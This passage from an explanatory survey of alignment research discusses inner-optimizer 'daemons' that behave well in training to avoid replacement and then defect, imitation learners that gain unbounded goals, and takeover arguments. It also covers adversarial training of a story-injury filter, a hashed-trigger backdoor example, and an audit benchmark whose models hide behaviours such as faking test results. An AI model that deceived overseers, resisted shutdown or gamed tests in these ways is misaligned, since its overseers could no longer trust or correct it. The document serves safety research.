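Christiano agreed and distinguished two kinds of daemon. An upstream daemon pursues something that happens to produce the desired result in training, as a taste for sweet food once helped people survive and have children. A downstream daemon pursues something that the desired result leads to. For example, it might predict well so that developers don't replace it before it can do something else.

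The argument about small circuits applies only to downstream daemons, because an upstream daemon does not reason about whether to predict well. Christiano thought upstream daemons were much more likely but easier to handle, since developers can test a model in a wider range of situations and see where its shortcut fails. A downstream daemon looks for the first chance to defect unnoticed. He admitted that the distinction is often unclear, and said people usually describe daemons as starting upstream and becoming downstream as they improve.

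Another commenter gave the example of a circuit that predicts an opponent's moves in a series of games. The circuit has to model the opponent, who may play one way during training and another way later. Christiano wanted either to exclude problems that already contain a goal-directed agent or to define "daemon" more carefully. Excluding them would be a problem for imitation, because the person being imitated is also a goal-directed agent.

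The alignment researcher Evan Hubinger later offered a counterexample. He considered a case in which the smallest circuit for some broad set of tasks works by searching for a good model of whichever task it is given. That search might select a deceptive model, and Hubinger argued that one could then construct a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive. In a comment on *Open question*, Christiano called this a "reasonably convincing negative answer" to his question.

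Christiano still considered penalising computation. In Hubinger's example, a circuit's internal search causes the problem, and the outer search for a small circuit may be harmless. Suppose developers had a safe way to search, and the people judging the model's forecasts understood why it was safer. If forecasts from safe and unsafe searches disagreed, the judges would trust the safe one, so training would reward the model for searching safely too. This requires safe search to work as well as unsafe search, and Christiano thought it "totally unclear" whether the idea would succeed.

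### Copying someone who plans

David Krueger described a more direct route from imitation to an inner optimizer in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). People make decisions partly by planning. A flexible model that learns to copy those decisions should learn something close to the planning process behind them, but probably not exactly that process, so it may become a planner with aims slightly different from theirs.

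Krueger's example is a person who plans only a limited time ahead. A shopkeeper, for instance, might order stock to make as much money as possible by December. A model could predict those orders by using a planner with the same deadline, or one that maximizes money indefinitely. The two planners might place the same orders for years, but the one with no deadline has far more reason to gather resources and stop anyone from shutting it down.

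Krueger was very uncertain how much this mattered. Small errors of imitation might be harmless, and developers might be able to choose models that cannot plan in this way.

Cohen and Hutter restate the worry as a claim that "achieve X optimally" is often simpler than "achieve X as a human would", so the model may learn the former. They reply that a model clever enough to take over the world should be able to distinguish human planning from optimal planning. They also argue that the model has to fit the whole dataset, and that a rule on which people act optimally in a few contexts and like people in all others is needlessly complicated.

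The reply works well when the data shows the difference. If the shopkeeper repeatedly turns down a larger profit that would arrive after December, the planner with no deadline predicts those choices badly and training corrects it. The reply works less well for choices the shopkeeper never faced, because training could have left a small error about the deadline uncorrected there.

### Would a good imitator take over?

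Cohen and Hutter published their general case in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. They argue that an advanced imitator of humans probably won't take control and let everyone die. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that did both would be easy to tell from a human, so it would be imitating very poorly, and an advanced imitator should imitate well.

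No human has had the power to take over, so history provides little evidence of what people would do with it. But an imitator of ordinary people would first have to acquire that power, which no person has managed to do. This argument is weaker against a daemon that imitates perfectly until one decisive moment, so Cohen and Hutter also respond to several scenarios in which that might happen.

They call Christiano's 2016 story the "Cartesian Demon Argument", after Descartes' worry that a demon might be producing everything he saw. Their main reply develops Cohen's earlier one. If the inhabitants choose at random from important and exploitable data streams, a predictor could use a program that makes the same choice without them. With the made-up numbers in the table above, both programs need 350 bits to pick out the right stream. The program with the inhabitants needs another 140 bits, so the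 direct program is shorter if it can define "important and exploitable" in fewer than 140.

Christiano had argued in 2016 that it probably can't. The definition has to refer to the universal prior, and he thought that describing the prior in its own language would take far more bits than describing a world where life evolves. Cohen thought the inhabitants would face a similar overhead. Nobody has written either program, so the comparison remains open.

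Cohen and Hutter argue more convincingly that the difficulty of locating the camera does not in itself favour the inhabitants, who have to locate it too. Any advantage must come from a simpler way to narrow the choice. They also argue that if the demon explanation were simpler, people should believe it about their own world. Wyeth's point weakens this argument, because people already know that they are observers inside the world, which Solomonoff induction does not assume.

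Cohen and Hutter note that Christiano considers the argument possibly, rather than likely, correct for the advanced AI systems people will eventually build. That fits the doubts he expressed in 2018.

The paper considers deceptive alignment in neural networks. It argues that part of the network must already compute what a human would do, and that a deceptive inner optimizer's only useful job throughout training is to pass that answer along. The paper says "A rock could do that" and concludes that training should replace the optimizer with something simpler or put its parameters to better use. This argument is close to Christiano's reason for suspecting that the smallest circuit has no daemon, and it faces a similar difficulty if the computation that predicts the human is itself a search that can produce a deceptive model.

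In the paper, Cohen and Hutter also answer two arguments from Yudkowsky. First, he argues that good prediction requires choosing what to think about, so a subsystem that makes those choices might seize resources to predict better. They reply that the subsystem's choices have only ever affected the calculation it is part of, so it has no reason to believe they can affect anything outside it. Second, he argues that a model of human planning must itself be able to plan. They accept this, but point out that a model can work out a plan without carrying it out. For example, it can compute which emails a person would send to order computers without sending any.

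Their conclusion covers models that only imitate. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers of today's leading language models start with a purely predictive model and then train it with RL, using a penalty based on KL divergence to keep its behaviour close to the original. Like Byrnes's Pac-Man program, the finished model has a reward to pursue, so the case for pure imitation does not directly cover it.

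## Worst-case guarantees and the 2022 disagreement with Yudkowsky

Developers usually measure how well a model does on average, but a model with an excellent average can still do something disastrous on rare inputs. Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million outputs. Developers who check 30,000 outputs have a 0.3% chance of seeing a failure, but the model will fail about 30 times in 300 million outputs of ordinary use. Christiano therefore wanted a worst-case guarantee, an assurance that a model won't fail catastrophically on any input. In 2018 he said the difficulty of getting one was among the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with existing methods might be impossible.

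Christiano distinguished between benign and malign failures. In a benign failure, a model meets a situation it can't handle and performs badly. It may behave erratically or leave an opening for an attacker, as a bug in ordinary software might, and the result could still be terrible if enough is at stake. In a malign failure, the model competently pursues a goal its users never intended. Christiano thought malign failures were less likely and that developers might be able to rule them out completely. He didn't think it was necessary or possible to do the same for benign failures.

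The distinction between them is not always clear. If an AI predicts what a person wants and then searches for the plan that best fits the prediction, even a small error can make the search work against the person. Christiano hoped to make the distinction clearer by aiming for an AI that accepts correction instead of one that acts optimally, but he called this hope highly speculative.

In *Alignment Newsletter #43*, the alignment researcher Rohin Shah (2019) pointed out that no AI can avoid every catastrophe, because some environments produce a terrible outcome whatever the AI does. An overseer therefore has to judge both how things turn out and whether the AI's actions would foreseeably cause harm.

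### Three methods

In 2018 Christiano listed three methods: adversarial training, verification and transparency. He had invented none of them and was not working on them at the time. For each, he assumed an overseer who could recognise a malign failure from a model's input and output. He thought other safety researchers were so pessimistic about reliability partly because they imagined models much smarter than their overseers. He hoped amplification would keep the overseer smarter than the model.

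In adversarial training, an adversary searches for inputs that make the model fail catastrophically, and developers train the model on whatever it finds. With unlimited computing power, the adversary could try every possible situation until no failures remained. A real adversary will miss some failures. Christiano imagined that finding the Nth failure takes 2^N seconds, so the 25th takes about a year and the 35th takes more than a thousand years. The world is far more complex than any training process, so it will expose failures that the adversary never found.

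Developers can make the adversary's job easier. They can amplify it, so that it puts far more thought into the search than the model can. They can also let it win by finding a line of reasoning in the model that would lead to catastrophe in other circumstances, even if it can't construct them. They might even let it alter some of the model's internal computation, though an adversary with too much of this power could make any model fail. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, which came out of research that Christiano mentored at OpenAI, adopts his target of a model that always behaves "acceptably" and earns a high reward on average.

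Verification means searching for a mathematical proof that no input makes the model behave badly. Checking inputs one by one is hopeless, since there are more possible 300-bit inputs than atoms in the observable universe. A proof can cover them all by solving a looser problem. For example, a tiny network might compute a = x and b = −x, for some x between −1 and 1, and output a + b, which is always 0. A verifier that ignores the link between a and b, and uses only the fact that each lies between −1 and 1, can still prove that the output never exceeds 2, which is enough if only outputs above 3 are catastrophic.

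Proofs like this are extremely hard for large models, and nobody knows how to define what counts as catastrophic. Christiano suggested using a model of the overseer as the definition. This model could be very slow, because users would never run it. Amplification could then extend the method one round at a time. Developers who trust a model of one person also have a trusted model of many copies of that person working together, and can use it to verify the next AI. The first round would still need a trusted starting point, perhaps a weaker model or a narrow range of questions.

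Shah thought this was possible in theory but would take a great deal of compute, because a verifier has to consult the definition many times. Christiano replied that running the definition would take only somewhat more compute than running the model. He also thought that verification might add little compute if the safety property was easy to satisfy and the model's main task was hard. Shah agreed that the compute required was not a clear obstacle in every case.

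Transparency means looking inside a model during training to see what it is computing. Christiano imagined aliens who breed humans to solve alien mathematics problems. After a few generations, every human solves every problem the aliens set, and tests of behaviour show nothing wrong. If the aliens could look inside the humans' heads, they might discover that the humans cooperate only because they expect to die otherwise, and would act very differently if they saw a chance to escape.

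Christiano thought transparency was much better suited to finding malign failures than benign ones. Training makes part of a model intelligent only through what that part does on the training data. A part that never does anything in training can't plan a takeover, so a malign failure must reuse machinery that was active in training. Inspectors could look for that machinery while the model handles ordinary training data, without guessing which input would trigger the failure. He warned that the argument was "extremely subtle" and easy to get wrong.

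Understanding a model this deeply probably takes someone much smarter than the model, so Christiano again hoped to use an amplified overseer. If developers train away every failure that inspectors find and they understand, the failures they don't understand may remain. Christiano thought that developers who doubted their methods at all should treat a single potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

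Earlier versions of Christiano's list also included implicit ensembles, such as Bayesian neural networks, which keep many possible predictors instead of one. If the predictors disagree about an unfamiliar input, the system can treat that as a warning. Christiano became pessimistic enough about ensembles to drop them from the list, though he still thought the area might contain useful techniques.

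Shah supported research on the remaining methods because they could remove some failures, but he saw no reason to expect a strong argument that they had removed every malign one. For example, an adversary might find all the failures without anyone being able to show that it had.

In *My research methodology* (2021), Christiano aimed to find a competitive training method for which nobody can tell a plausible story of how it leads an AI to strategically deceive people and resist correction. He put the chance of success at 25–50%. His own iterated amplification did not meet this standard. For example, an AI trained on huge numbers of videos might learn to predict even what code is running on a computer that no camera shows. If the training process found this knowledge through a search too complex to break into questions for human or AI helpers, the helpers can't get at what the AI knows, so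 they can't tell whether a plan that looks good on video involves hacking the cameras.

### Attacking a story filter

*Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) reports a test of adversarial training on a small problem at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. A language model read three sentences of a story and wrote the next one. Any new injury to a character counted as a catastrophe. A second model, the classifier, scored each proposed sentence and blocked those that seemed to contain an injury.

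The team first trained the classifier on 166,210 labelled passages, mostly harmless. Contractors then wrote passages describing injuries that it failed to detect, which gave 1,492 new training examples, and GPT-3 paraphrased these to produce 12,514 more. Finally, contractors used a tool that highlighted the most influential words and suggested replacements, adding another 4,904. The team trained a new classifier after each kind of attack, using the same total number of examples each time.

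| Measure | Before adversarial training | After all three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to find a failure without the tool | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Average time to find a failure with the tool | 13 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Injuries missed in ordinary passages | 2 of 2,447 | 2 of 2,447 |
| Harmless passages blocked | 25.5% | 24.5% |

Finding a failure took about twice as long, and the remaining failures tended to be less blatant, but contractors could still make the classifier fail in under an hour. Raters found the filtered stories almost as good as unfiltered ones. The test on ordinary passages could show little improvement, since the first classifier missed only two injuries.

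The lead author, Daniel Ziegler, told Daniel Filan in the interview *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that the results were "a little bit disappointing". The team had hoped for far greater reliability, and other kinds of attack would probably still work. Ziegler credited Christiano with separating the problem of judging an AI's actions correctly from the problem of making sure it never takes a disastrous one. The experiment dealt only with preventing disasters, since most people can recognise an injury in a story.

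Ziegler and colleagues also described a failure that trial and error would be very unlikely to find. A model might misbehave only when SHA-256, a standard scrambling function, gives an output starting with 80 binary zeros for the model's input, which happens for about one in 10^24 inputs. An adversary that inspected the model's weights might notice this rule.

### Auditing models with hidden behaviours

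Other researchers have hidden problems in models to see whether auditors can find them. In a 2025 exercise by Marks and colleagues, three of four human teams discovered that a model was secretly aiming to exploit flaws in its reward. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used an AI investigator instead of human teams and tested it on 56 models.

Each model had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests or a habit of giving Anthropic researchers only positive feedback. The team taught each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it, and used one of two methods to train the model not to confess, which gave 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. In each attempt, the investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned a model, usually with one extra tool, and then made ten guesses. The attempt succeeded if any guess was right.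 The investigator made 16 attempts for each model and tool.

| What the investigator could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary chat | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus another AI writing varied passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus another AI setting up conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Chat, plus another AI writing varied openings for the model's answers | 51.6% |
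| Chat, plus a change to the model's internal activity meant to make it honest | 22.3% |

Tools that read or altered the models' internals did worse than the best prompting tools. On the models easiest to audit, they raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by 3 to 4 percentage points. In the hardest group, the average success rate across all tools was 22.2%.

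Internal tools did help in some cases. The investigator spotted one model's bias against AI regulation in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone, and in 8 of 16 with a tool that picks out concepts active inside the model. But two of the prompting tools each succeeded in 15 of 16. Another model faked solutions to impossible programming problems by writing the expected test results into its code. The internal tool pointed to competitive programming, but the investigator still failed to work out the behaviour.

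Christiano wanted assurance against every malign failure, but even with the best of these tools, investigators missed the hidden behaviour in 42% of attempts. Sheshadri and colleagues had also implanted narrow behaviours on purpose, and a motive that develops throughout training may be harder to find. But they thought more capable investigators might make better use of the tools.

### Estimating failures nobody has seen

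The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants a method that works even if no adversary or auditor has ever seen the model fail. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, describes the plan to estimate the probability of catastrophe from the model's weights, then train the model until the estimate is acceptably low.

The main rule is never to assume that unseen cases resemble the ones already seen. Suppose we want to estimate whether more of the numbers up to 2^30 have an even or an odd number of prime factors. Each number scores +1 if the count is even and −1 if it is odd, and in a check of 1,000 numbers, 520 score +1 and 480 score −1. Ordinary sampling puts the average score at 40/1,000 = 0.04. ARC's kind of estimator starts from the presumption that the scores balance out and corrects only for the numbers checked, which gives 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004.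 If the presumption is wrong, ARC expects some underlying structure to explain why, and the estimate has to account for that structure.

ARC has an algorithm that estimates the average output of simple neural networks more efficiently than sampling. But this result holds on average over networks with random weights, and training adds structure to a network. ARC plans to record this structure as it forms, because cryptography could in theory hide it in a finished network, just as it could hide a daemon in a circuit. The author says that ARC doesn't yet fully understand even one non-trivial example of this step.

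ARC also hopes to detect anomalies, cases where a model's output looks good for the wrong reasons. Detecting them could expose a deceptive model. But the author can't explain how this would work, and writes that nobody has turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. Anomaly detection is "mostly on the back burner" while ARC studies why models perform well in training.

### What Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed about

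In 2022 Yudkowsky published *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. His low bar for success was a powerful AI that completes some pivotal feat of engineering with less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He thought almost all the difficulty lay in making everyone's death less than certain.

Christiano responded with 19 agreements and 27 disagreements in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that powerful AI had a good chance of permanently taking control from humanity. But he thought Yudkowsky was far more confident than his arguments justified.

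Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that training an AI to maximise reward doesn't generally make it want reward. Once an AI is capable enough, many different motives would lead it to perform well in training in order to preserve its influence, as a downstream daemon does. Good results are therefore little evidence of what it wants.

Christiano also agreed with Yudkowsky that a model trained to imitate what someone would do if they were trying to be nice is more likely to learn to predict the physical process that produced the data than to learn to be nice in general. Errors in the data strengthen this tendency. If tired raters predictably mislabel 200 of 10,000 answers, training favours a model that predicts the raters, because it reproduces those 200 errors and a nice model doesn't. One commenter accepted the general point but was unsure which of the two a real system would learn.

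Christiano called Yudkowsky unreasonably pessimistic about interpretability, the study of what happens inside models, and mostly ignorant of the field. He agreed that interpretability was hard and that many other people were too optimistic about it. The *AuditBench* results fit this moderate view, since tools for examining models' internals exposed some hidden behaviours but were unreliable.

They also disagreed about whether researchers could study deception in advance. Yudkowsky had argued that many problems would stay hidden because an AI might change its behaviour to look aligned. Christiano replied that researchers could study this tendency beforehand and, if they solved it, could then study the problems it would have hidden. *AuditBench* shows that researchers can at least practise searching for hidden behaviours, though its models hide them because researchers trained them to.

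Christiano thought animal breeding was a better analogy for training than natural selection, because developers can deliberately shape what a model learns. If people bred humans to be friendly and to accept correction, he expected the results to hold across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest friendly humans kept running the programme carefully, he thought it might break down only far beyond current human abilities. But breeding for good behaviour can also produce people who cooperate out of fear, as in his own story of the alien breeders.

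Yudkowsky was fairly confident that developers couldn't build powerful AI by imitating human thoughts, because too much of human thinking is hidden. Christiano found this plausible but not obvious. After five years of progress in language models, he thought there was "something more like a 50-50 chance" that imitating human thought would be economically competitive when AI transforms the world. He also pointed to methods between copying each step of a person's reasoning and training only on results.

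Frontier developers in 2026 combine text prediction with a lot of RL. They would have little reason to add so much RL if imitation alone were competitive, so the estimate now looks too high for pure imitation. But the models still get much of their language and knowledge from human text, which fits Christiano's point about methods in between.

Christiano stressed that imitating human thought, like most of the points on his list, was not part of his central plan. His research focused on cases where almost everything goes wrong, but he thought much of humanity's chance of survival came from worlds where alignment is easier.
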